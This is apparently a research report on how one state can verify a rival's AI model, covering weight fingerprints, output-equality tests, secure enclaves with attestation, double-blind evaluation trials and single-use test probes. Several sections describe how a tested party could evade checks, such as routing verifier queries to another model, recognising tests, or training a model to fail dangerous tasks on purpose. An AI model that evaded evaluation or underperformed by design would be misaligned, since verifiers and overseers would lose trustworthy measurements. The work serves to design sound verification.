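The government was accusing Anthropic of being a potential saboteur, so the company had an interest in describing itself as powerless. But according to S&P Global, the government's lawyer did not dispute in court that Anthropic had no access to a deployed Claude. He argued that the company might tamper with future updates. A verifier that accepts an updated model from a rival takes the same risk, so it must test the new version from the beginning.

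Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's o3 on its own machine, on a classified network, but uses it for weapons research and other scientific work rather than verification. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported a plan for OpenAI and Microsoft to install the model there.

These were all American companies supplying their own government, a customer they wanted to keep. Even under such friendly conditions, Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading closed model's weights in readable form to protect a test.

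### Checking that the copy is the deployed model

The tested party might hand over a different model from the one it uses, which Scher and Thiergart list among the main difficulties of evaluation between states. Verifiers can check a copy against the original by comparing either the files or the two models' behavior.

The verifier can compare files using a cryptographic hash function like the one in Bricman's *Hashmarks*. The function turns a set of weights $W$ into a short fingerprint $h = H(W)$. Changing a single bit of $W$ would give an entirely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. Suppose the owner publishes $h$ when it deploys a model and later gives the verifier weights $W'$. If $H(W') = h$, the verifier has the files the owner committed to. Such fingerprints are already routine. For example, DeepSeek's Hugging Face page for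 V4 Pro shows a 64-character fingerprint for a small file.

But the owner could publish the fingerprint of a model it doesn't use. To rule this out, an inspector would have to compute the fingerprint on the machines that serve the owner's users, which requires access to those machines and some assurance that no others serve them. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the same code and weights inside secure enclaves during both testing and deployment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that could show a test was run on the relevant model without revealing the model's details.

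Compressing a model's weights also changes their fingerprint, even if the model gives nearly the same answers. Hosts often do this to save memory, for instance by going from 16 bits per parameter to 8. CAISI chose to test the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, suggested that Z.ai served that version. A fingerprint also goes out of date when the developer releases a new version. DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Pro on August 13, 2026, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), so CAISI's April results describe the earlier version.

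Comparing outputs avoids the need to enter the owner's data center, provided the verifier can use the deployed service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a service and to a reference copy, collect several answers from each, and test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Their best tests use a measure known as the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two answers from the copy, $y$ and $y'$ two answers from the service, and $k$ a measure of how similar two pieces of text are. Then

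$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many answers. If the copy and the service are the same model, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source do, and the result is zero. A clearly positive result means that something differs.

Using an average of 10 answers per prompt, one such test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Answers from 11 of the services had a different distribution from those generated with Meta's published weights. Hosts may compress or adjust a model to save money or add features, so a mismatch need not mean fraud, but evidently a service may not be running the published weights unchanged.

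A mismatch may occur even when the weights are the same. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which different serving software changed a model's outputs with the same weights and settings. Its method uses the verifier's copy to calculate how likely the claimed model would be to give each of the service's answers, and counts how often the result is suspiciously extreme. The method first estimates the temperature the service used, and it allows for ordinary differences in serving software. This reduces false alarms, but a small deliberate change may also fall within the allowance.

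Matching outputs don't prove that the deployed model is the one the owner handed over. The verifier has to send the comparison prompts to the owner's servers, so it cannot use its secret probes without exposing them. If it uses ordinary prompts, it learns only that the two models behave alike on ordinary prompts. The owner could have trained the deployed version to behave differently in rare cases, or could route the verifier's queries to the model it handed over and its own military's queries to a different one.

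An exact copy of the weights lacks the rest of the deployed system. CAISI added no outside filters to its copies, so it warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's hosted services might give different results from its own tests, especially on security and safeguards. But testing a copy can show which behavior comes from the weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that DeepSeek's models kept to Chinese political positions on CAISI's machines, where the company's own service could not have filtered the answers.

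For a verifier looking for dangerous abilities, missing tools matter more than missing filters. CAISI ran its multi-step tasks with a generic program that lets a model issue commands and read the results, and it partly attributes its relatively low SWE-Bench Verified scores to such choices. A state may have spent years building better tools for its model, and the same weights could do far more with them. The owner could also hand over its tools and system prompts, and both sides could fingerprint those files too. But the verifier still wouldn't know whether the owner had withheld better ones.

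## Running the model and the test together in a secure enclave

A secure enclave could in principle protect both the probes and the weights. The owner sends the weights and the verifier sends the probes into a protected part of a computer, where the model answers the probes. Only the results that both sides agreed beforehand to release come out. Neither side has to trust the other to delete anything, but both have to trust the chip that protects the enclave and the software running inside it.

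### Memory the operator cannot read

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read every program's memory, including any probe a model is working on. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are enclave technologies that block this access to the memory of a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that shares the physical machine with other software.

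Trask and colleagues explain that when an enclave starts, the processor generates a new encryption key and keeps it in dedicated hardware that no software can read. The processor uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Programs in the enclave encrypt whatever they write to disk, and the processor destroys its key when the enclave stops. The operator can still switch the machine off, and can see when data goes in or out and roughly how much.

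Large models run on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover the GPUs too. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes two ways to do this. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, have built-in enclave features. A protected program on the main processor can encrypt the weights and probes for such a GPU, which decrypts them in its private memory and disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run. If the GPU is older, the machine can give the enclave sole access to it, but the data then travels between the two chips unencrypted, and the guide warns that this arrangement is not fully secure.

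### Checking the software before releasing the secrets

Encrypted memory doesn't protect the probes if a program inside the enclave saves them for the model's owner. Both sides therefore need to know exactly what software is running in the enclave before they send anything.

The computer starts in layers: firmware loads an operating system, which loads the programs that will run the test. Before each layer hands over control, it computes a hash of the next one, which engineers call a *measurement*. A common method combines these hashes in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. If $L_i$ is the $i$th layer and $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, the register's value after that layer is

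$$r_i = H(r_{i-1} \,\Vert\, H(L_i)).$$

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so altering any layer changes the final value $r$.

Measurement detects only changes to the files it covers. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems, eight of them serious enough to let an attacker get around the system's privacy guarantees. In one case, the enclave read configuration files after taking its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those files to load harmful code without changing the measurement.

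The verifier also needs proof that the measurements came from a real enclave. The manufacturer builds unique secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key $k$, and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. To request a statement from the chip, the verifier sends a random number $n$. The enclave has already created its own pair of keys, one private and one public, and supplies the public key $e$. The chip then returns

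$$A = (r, e, n, \sigma), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(r, e, n).$$

This signed statement is an *attestation*. The verifier checks that a genuine chip produced the signature $\sigma$, that $n$ is the number the verifier just sent (which rules out a replayed statement), and that $r$ has the expected value. It can then use $e$ to encrypt data so that only this enclave can read it. The owner makes the same checks with its own random number.

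Each side must be able to connect the running software to source code it has read in order to know what value of $r$ to expect. Compiling the same source code twice often produces slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time. A *reproducible build* removes such differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same file and the same measurement. If the owner has substituted another version, one honest person can expose this by rebuilding the program and publishing the different value. Without reproducible builds, the two sides can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or adopt a program that a third party has built and checked. If one side builds the program and hands it over, the other has little assurance that it matches the source.

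Only the chip company can rebuild the lowest layers, which are the processor's internal code and security firmware. Both sides therefore have to trust the manufacturer for these layers, which is hard for at least one of two rival states.

Once the checks succeed, the owner can release the weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the encrypted weights may sit on ordinary storage while a separate server holds the decryption key. The enclave sends its attestation to this server, which checks it and returns the key in a form only the enclave can read. Anyone who can change the server's rules can obtain the key, so a cautious state would keep the server on its own premises. A verifier could protect its probes the same way, with a second key server that the tested party doesn't control.

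### Code that one side wants to hide

Cryptographers often explain this kind of calculation with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. An enclave can do this by running a short program that both have read. The program receives the two figures, outputs which is larger, deletes both figures and shuts down.

Testing an AI model is harder because the programs may themselves contain secrets. The owner's inference code reveals how the model is built, and the verifier's code may reveal how answers are scored or what the verifier is looking for. If each side could submit code that the other had never seen, the owner's program could copy the probes out of the enclave, and the verifier's could copy the weights. Attestation would confirm which program was running, but not that the program was safe.

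Trask and colleagues propose that each side reveal most of its code and black out only the sensitive parts. A complicated inference program consists largely of elementary operations from public libraries, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. The two sides can agree on a list of operations that do not send data over a network or write it anywhere it could leak. Software in the enclave then confirms that the blacked-out code calls only operations on this list. The verifier learns that the hidden code performs only permitted operations, but not which ones. The verifier can black out parts of its scoring code in the same way.

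The list does not stop hidden code from smuggling a secret out in the result. A scoring program could replace the last few digits of the score with a piece of the model's weights. The best protection is to fix the form of the output and keep it small. A score rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits, far too little to hold a useful part of a large model. A verifier that reads every answer learns more about the model's behavior, but the owner has to release much more information.

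The list also doesn't exclude a model that its owner has trained to fail at dangerous tasks, because a neural network consists only of arithmetic that the list permits.

In the power-grid test, the verifier would put everything into the enclave, including the tools and the scoring rule. The model could open files and run commands there, and perhaps the only output would be a yes or no on whether it found the planted flaw. The two sides would also have to confine those commands, since a model skilled at finding software flaws might find one in the enclave's own software.

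An enclave can also support tests that an ordinary API does not allow. Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers an enclave platform, describes a design from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. In this design, an auditor could record and alter a model's internal values, as it could with a copy of the weights, while controls on outgoing data limit what leaves the enclave. The model's owner would need to watch those controls closely, because internal values can reveal more about the model than scores do.

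### A rehearsal with public material

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on other people's private data, tried the procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government testing body. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which was deliberately small. It used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology data set, in place of AISI's secret questions.

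Each organization kept its material on its own server and offered a fake version in the same format, so a researcher could write the evaluation program without seeing the real material. Both organizations reviewed the program and the rules for its inputs and outputs, then approved it. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. It received the files over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

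Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. Participants asked for a simpler way to see that the system was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser.

The trial showed that two organizations could agree on a computation and run it on this hardware. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would trust the hardware with real secrets, since neither could have lost anything. GPT-2's design was also public, so the trial avoided the problem of hidden inference code.

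In March 2026, OpenMined gained another partner in the American government when CAISI signed a research agreement with it to study evaluations in which models, data or test questions must stay confidential. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the reasons for secrecy could include national security, and the work will use PySyft, OpenMined's software for managing such tests. The announcement doesn't name a model or commit to a particular test, but CAISI clearly has a use for the method, because it sent its secret PortBench tasks to cloud APIs when it tested American models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the office has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

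### Testing Gemini with unseen prompts

On August 27, 2026, Google announced the first trial in which the model's weights and the test prompts were both actually secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google DeepMind has not released. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test maintained by MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

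The procedure that Trask and colleagues set out for such tests has seven steps:

1. The owner gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts and pays for an enclave with a GPU. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
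4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake model or test for the other to practice on.
5. Each side uploads its real files and its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each side receives the other's code, along with confirmation that the blacked-out parts use only permitted operations, and decides whether to approve it.
7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side or sides they have chosen.

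The real files enter the enclave at step 5, before either side has approved the other's code. This is safe only if the software they checked at step 3 waits for both approvals. More cautious parties could hold back the decryption keys until both had finished reviewing each other's code.

The trial used one machine on Google Cloud, with Intel's enclave technology and a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them, so it received the full answers as well as scores. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see either evaluator's prompts or responses, and that the evaluators could not see the weights.

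Trask and colleagues give no scores in the paper. Their main finding is that legal agreements and code review, rather than the speed of the hardware, are now the main obstacle to arranging such a test. Two rival states would probably find both harder, because their reviewers would be looking for deliberate traps in each other's code and would have to start again whenever one side changed its program.

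### Google's part in the guarantee

Google owned the model and operated the cloud on which the test ran. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the arrangement as cryptographic proof that both sides' material remained private. However, Trask and colleagues admit three weaknesses, all of which increased how much the evaluators had to trust Google.

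The most important problem is hidden code. The allow-list requires inference code built from public operations, but Gemini's code used some of Google's own operations. Rewriting it would have taken too much engineering work, so neither AVERI nor the software could check all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's model program sensibly exchanged data with the rest of the enclave through a local channel rather than a network, but that alone doesn't prevent a program from opening another connection. The evaluators had to trust that the code they couldn't check did not copy the prompts.

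They also could not independently reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build uses private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the same source gets a different file.

The third weakness is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. In principle, a dishonest Google could have vouched for software that wasn't running in the enclave. There is no sign that it did, and it had good commercial reasons not to.

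According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave's basic guarantee is that breaking it would require the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer to work together against the user. This guarantee is most useful to a verifier when the cloud provider has no stake in the test, but here the cloud provider was also the tested party. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because it ran on Microsoft's cloud and relied on Microsoft and NVIDIA to check the attestation. Rival states could likewise put the machine with a third party, and each could check the chip's signature itself. They would also need to guard the machine, because enclaves offer limited protection against someone who can open it and tamper with the hardware.

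The participants wrote the paper themselves, and its authors come from Google, AVERI, Singapore's institute, OpenMined and MLCommons. Their openness about the weaknesses makes the account more credible, but it does not replace an attempt by outsiders to break the system.

### What the protection costs

The reports on both trials give an overhead of less than 5%, which is the extra computing that the enclave features add to a calculation on an H100. The figure in the 2026 paper comes from a 2023 technical blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the H100. Neither report includes a measurement of the overhead for the model used in its trial.

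An enclave without a GPU is far slower. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that ran the model on an ordinary processor, using Nitro Enclaves on Amazon's cloud. They gave Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits each, 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general-knowledge questions, summaries and replies to toxic messages. For comparison, they also ran the same compressed model without an enclave and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

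| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores at the enclave's hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of cores without one. It cost 2.2 times as much per token, mainly because it needed a larger machine and half of that machine's cores did not run the model. Not using a GPU raised the cost much more. The paper says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but this matches the four-core machine without an enclave. By the figures in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

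At 1.84 tokens a second, generating 4,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take more than 12 days, compared with less than three hours on the GPU. But the enclave run would cost only about $116, so even a slow enclave is cheap for a small model and a modest number of questions.

Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished system with GPU enclaves would have an overhead "as small as 5×", which is far more than 5%. Their figure is a forecast, and NVIDIA's comes from a company that sells the chips, so the real overhead of a large test remains uncertain. Even a fivefold overhead may matter little to states checking compliance with a treaty. If a server with eight GPUs rents for about $23,000 a month, a month's worth of ordinary computation would cost about $115,000 in the enclave.

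### Connecting the test to the deployed model

Schnabl and colleagues' design also helps to show that the owner deploys the same model it submitted for testing. After the test, the enclave signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions, and posts it to a public log. Anyone can then see what score the model with that hash received, without seeing the model or the questions.

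When the owner later offers the model to users, it loads the weights into another enclave. The software there computes the weights' hash and stops if it does not match the one in the log. With each response, the user receives a signed statement linking the prompt and response to the audited model and its score. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of security and AI researchers, reports that Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that would similarly attribute outputs to a particular set of weights.

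This gives users good evidence about the answers they receive. But like a fingerprint of the weights, it gives a verifier no evidence about whether a rival state is running a more dangerous model on other machines.

### Putting the host's ordinary service in enclaves

*Confidential inference* uses enclaves for a service that runs all the time, rather than setting them up for one test and then shutting them down. The host runs its model inside the enclaves, and customers send encrypted prompts that the host should be unable to read. A verifier could then test the service as a customer, without negotiating a separate program for each test.

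Pattern Labs and Anthropic's guide gives a reference design for such a service, but does not describe one that Anthropic operates. The design involves a model owner, a user and a service provider that supplies the computers, none of whom trusts the others. After attestation, a program in the enclave obtains the key to the weights, then loads and runs the model. The user also checks an attestation, then encrypts its prompt with the enclave's public key and receives an encrypted answer. All three parties should be able to inspect the program's source code and confirm that the running version matches it.

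The term can mislead a verifier, because a service may protect the weights without protecting the prompts. In one version, the service provider decrypts each prompt before passing it to the enclave. The enclave still hides the weights from the provider, but the provider can read and save every prompt. A verifier needs the version in which its prompts stay encrypted until they reach the enclave.

The verifier must also find out which model answered. The guide recommends a general-purpose loading program that works with many models, so that developers do not have to change and recheck it for each new model. But an attestation of that program alone does not identify the weights it has loaded, so the host could still run a different model for the verifier under the same approved program. Adding a hash of the weights to the attestation, as Schnabl and colleagues do, would let the verifier detect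 the switch.

Encryption does not hide the account or the timing of requests, so the host could still recognize a test and send it to machines with different settings, unless the attestation also covers those settings. A host that cannot read prompts also has to run its misuse filters inside the enclave, and the host and the verifier would have to agree on what the filters may report. If the filters could send suspicious prompts to the host for review, they would reveal the probes the verifier most wants to hide.

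Each new version of the enclave program has a new measurement, so the verifier must review that version before sending more probes. The verifier must also refuse attestations from outdated software, even software it previously approved, because a host could restart an old version with a known security flaw and use the flaw to get at the data inside.

For occasional tests between rivals, a purpose-built enclave seems easier to defend. Both sides can freeze the software, inspect it as long as they need and limit the output to a score. Confidential inference is more useful for repeated checks on what ordinary users receive, but the verifier has to accept a larger and more changeable system run by the other side.

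### Models that need many GPUs

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, though Trask and colleagues call it "frontier-class". The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, at roughly 800 gigabytes, would fill ten such GPUs. A model with three terabytes of weights would need 38 GPUs, spread over at least five ordinary eight-GPU servers.

When a model is split across several GPUs, each GPU holds part of it and passes intermediate results to the others, often many times for every token. Those results depend on both the weights and the probe, so the connections between GPUs must be protected as well as their memory. Every machine must also prove to the others that it is running approved software. Otherwise, the host could insert an unprotected machine and record the data it receives.

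Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the H100's enclave features did not support several GPUs working together. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's guide does not cover the security of connections between GPUs. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned after the 2024 trial that even encrypted connections might leak information, because the timing of messages can reflect how the model is built.

According to FAR.AI's account of the workshop, the enclaves available by May 2026 were still typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale when the models' weights took up several terabytes. One speaker discussed near-term ways to overcome this. Trask and colleagues name large groups of H100 or B200 GPUs with encrypted connections as their next goal.

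Compressing the model partly solves the problem. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave can compress the owner's weights and sign a statement that the smaller version came from the original. This assures the verifier that the owner has not substituted an unrelated model. But the enclave must be able to handle the full weights to compress them, and the smaller model may perform worse. In their experiment, the compressed Llama scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge than the full version on a GPU, partly because it also had less room for text. If an agreement limits dangerous abilities, the verifier could mistake such a loss for evidence that the original model was within the limit.

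## Using each probe only once

A verifier that cannot get the weights and does not trust an enclave can still test the model on the host's servers. It assumes that the host keeps every probe, so it uses each one only once. Even if the host's log is complete, no later test will contain a probe from it.

This method needs only access to the model and a steady supply of new questions. Truong and colleagues recommend something similar for commercial testing. They say test makers who hide their questions must also rotate the hidden sets, write new questions or limit how often each question is exposed.

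*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) gives a simple proof that repeating a known test is risky. Suppose a task has infinitely many inputs, and let $S$ be the finite set of inputs in the test. A model can memorize the right answers for $S$ and give a wrong answer on every other input. A perfect score on a test the developer knew in advance therefore doesn't guarantee a right answer on any other input. This is the worst case, and few developers would build such a useless model, but a rival could build a milder version unless it has to finish the model before it sees $S$.

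### What the host can still do

Using each probe only once does not prevent special treatment during the test, because the host can send a new question to a different version of the model as easily as a repeated one. Some testers even have to identify themselves in advance. MLCommons (2026), which maintains the AILuminate safety test, makes agreements with AI providers before sending them thousands of prompts about weapons and crime, because the providers' abuse detection systems would otherwise react.

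A log of 1,495 used probes also shows the host the subjects that worry the verifier and the questions' usual format and difficulty. The host can write thousands of similar questions and train its next model on them, so the model may do better on the next test even though no question repeats. The verifier can change the subjects and formats each time, but this makes it harder to compare one year's results with the next.

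### Sending everything at once

If the verifier spreads a test over several weeks, the host can study the first week's probes and adjust the model before the second. Sending all the probes at once prevents this. Buchsbaum and colleagues compare this approach to the SAT, which candidates take together on a few fixed dates. In 2017, the College Board tested 1.8 million students with only seven versions of the exam.

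Fixed testing dates would also reduce the number of probes a verifier needs. If a rival state has six models ready on the same day, the verifier can use the same probes on all six and then retire those probes. But a model finished the day after would go untested until the next date.

A time limit makes it harder for the host to have people write or correct the answers. If the verifier sends 1,495 questions and allows an hour, and a person needs ten minutes for each answer, the host would need about 250 people working at once. A state could assemble them, though it would have more trouble keeping the operation secret. The limit doesn't prevent automatic methods, since a server can switch to another model or apply a filter in a fraction of a second.

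The verifier also has to give an honest model enough time to answer, and the host has an incentive to exaggerate how much time the model needs. Tasks with many steps are even harder to protect. In the power-grid test, the model might open files and run programs for hours, and the verifier cannot send every input at the start because later inputs depend on what the model does.

### How many probes a verifier needs

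Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to 1% of the prompts in some hazard area, and call each such answer a failure. If each probe independently has probability $p$ of producing a failure, the chance of seeing none in $n$ probes is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the verifier needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

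when $p = 0.01$. It therefore needs 299 probes. Five hazard areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, need 1,495. If the rival releases six versions a year and the verifier tests each one separately, it uses up 8,970 probes a year.

This estimate is low in some respects. If the true failure rate is 1% in all five areas, the chance of seeing at least one failure in every area is about 78%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 457 probes per area, or 13,710 a year. Detecting a failure rate of 0.1% instead of 1% takes 2,995 probes per area, or nearly 90,000 a year. The probes must also differ from one another, because 299 rewordings of one question may all succeed or fail together.

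Tests of ability can need far fewer probes. If a model can find the planted flaw in half of all power-grid tasks, five tasks give a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. But if the host has made the model fail on purpose, extra tasks of the same kind will not help.

### What the probes cost

Published costs per question vary by a factor of more than 80,000, mainly because machines write some questions and experts write others.

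At the cheap end, *MMBench-Live* (2026) describes an automated system that refreshes a set of 6,000 questions about images for about $30, or half a cent each. Manual checks of samples found that 96.06% of the answers were correct. At that rate, a set of 299 questions would have about 12 wrong answers, too many for a verifier looking for three failures. *FinInteract* (2026) reports a cost of $0.31 per accepted question about company filings. Its system accepted about one in nine of the passages it tried, and the figure excludes the cost of having people check a sample of the results.

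Experts cost much more. For *PLawBench* (2026), 39 Chinese legal experts spent an average of three hours on each item, at a labor cost of more than 100 yuan, or about $14. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports paying the writers of biology questions at least $50 an hour. At that rate, a question that took three hours would cost $150, and a year's supply would cost about $1.3 million.

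GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has longer tasks. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that creating 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations cost $566,296, or about $429 a task. This outside estimate assumes that five people reviewed each task for 109 minutes at the normal wage for the occupation. It leaves out the time spent writing the tasks, and the paper calls it a probable lower bound.

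| Source of the cost | Kind of question | Cost of one | Cost of 8,970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MMBench-Live* | machine-written, about images | $0.005 | $45 |
| *FinInteract* | machine-written, about finance | $0.31 | $2,800 |
| *PLawBench* | expert-written, about law | at least $14 | at least $130,000 |
| *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* | professional tasks | $429 | $3.8 million |

Even the highest of these totals is small for a state, but the supply of qualified people is a tighter limit. At three hours each, 8,970 questions would take 15 people a year of full-time work. If a realistic power-grid task took an engineer a week, 8,970 such tasks would take nearly 200 people a year. Those people would need to know how attacks on power grids work, hold security clearances and have no more urgent work for their government.

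Language models can relieve the shortage by writing new probes. *FinInteract* used OpenAI models over an API to generate its questions, but a verifier that did this would reveal its probes to another company before the test began, so it should run the model on its own computers. Model-written probes also give the verifier less of an advantage, because the tested party can use a similar model to produce similar questions for practice.

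The tested party may also have far more money to spend on practice. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments for its models. That is more than 250 times the largest total in the table. Most of such a budget would buy general practice, but a state could spend a small part of it on the subjects it had seen in its rival's tests.

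### Keeping a reserve

A verifier that waits for a new model before writing questions may not have enough in time, so it needs a stockpile. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a test that has one. The test checks whether chatbots give harmful answers in 12 hazard categories, using 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 confidential ones for official grades. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool and published a tenth of the practice set. It also commissioned reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set while watching for signs that developers have fitted their models to the older ones.

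Three paid suppliers each wrote about a third of the prompts. MLCommons chose the suppliers from more than 25 candidates, required them to write new prompts spread evenly across the hazards, and kept ownership of everything they wrote. Fifteen volunteers then each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. According to Trask and colleagues, evaluators in the double-blind test gave Gemini unused reserve prompts, whose suppliers had worked under strict nondisclosure terms.

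But AILuminate reuses its prompts. MLCommons plans to replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer separate good models from bad ones, or that nearly every model passes them. When retired prompts leave a gap in one of the 12 categories, it commissions new ones to keep the categories balanced. MLCommons reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity under an independent framework called BenchRisk, compared with a median of 5 for the 26 tests assessed.

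Using each prompt only once would exhaust such a stockpile quickly. The official set has 1,000 prompts per hazard, so at 299 per test it would last for three versions of a model, or six months at the rate assumed above.

A stockpile of unused probes is also a target for spies. MLCommons wants volunteers from its member organizations, vetted members of the public and hired specialists to write prompts, because a wider group produces more varied ones. A state would have reason to keep the group small, since one disloyal writer could give the rival thousands of probes. It could limit the damage by having separate teams write separate parts of the stockpile, and by choosing the probes for each test at random shortly before sending them.

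Unused probes lose value as models improve. A question that was hard for last year's models may be easy for this year's, so a verifier that builds up a five-year reserve may have to discard much of it.

### Comparing models that answered different questions

If each model gets different questions, a higher score may only mean that the questions were easier. Suppose version A of a model solves 60% of its 299 tasks and version B solves 66% of a different 299. Even if the verifier drew both sets at random from the same pool, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 8 percentage points. If different people wrote the second set a year later, its average difficulty may also differ from the first set's.

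Giving both versions the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The verifier can get some of this benefit by repeating a small part of the test, a set of questions that test designers call *anchors*. If A and B both solve half of the anchors, they are probably about equally capable, and B's other questions were probably about 6 points easier.

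Item response theory, which MLCommons is adopting for AILuminate, makes this adjustment more exact. In its simplest form, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

The anchors have the same $b$ in both tests, so the verifier can use them to place A and B on one scale and then work out how difficult the new questions were. A few dozen anchors give only a rough adjustment, because each answer depends partly on luck.

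The host has already seen the anchors by the time the verifier repeats them. If the host has trained the new model on them, the anchor scores will rise, and the verifier will wrongly conclude that the model has become more capable and the new questions harder. A host that wants its model to look weak can instead train it to fail the old questions. The verifier can reduce this risk by using each anchor in only two consecutive tests and not revealing which questions will return. But as with decoys, the host can still prepare its model for every question in its log.

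The verifier can avoid repeating questions if it has a reference model to compare against. It could download a model with published weights, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and run every new probe on it before the test, on machines the verifier controls. This reveals nothing to the host and shows whether this year's questions are harder than last year's. The method works less well if different kinds of questions are hard for the tested model than for the reference model, or if the new questions are so hard that the reference model fails them all. The verifier could instead ask the host to run the previous version of the tested model alongside the new one on the same fresh questions, but it would have to trust that the host was running the old version.

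### What scores reveal about hidden probes

Reusing probes can be unsafe even when a verifier-hosted copy or an enclave keeps them from the tested party. If the tested party learns the scores, it can use them to decide what to change in its next model. After enough rounds, its model may suit those particular probes.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a cheater in a machine learning competition can beat chance using only the scores of earlier submissions, without knowing anything about the subject. Contestants submit answers to $n$ yes-or-no questions, and the organizer keeps the correct answers secret. The cheater submits $k$ lists of random answers, keeps the lists that got at least half right, and for each question takes the answer that most of these lists gave. The kept lists are on average slightly better than chance, and the majority vote adds up their small advantages.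 The combined list scores above 50% by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

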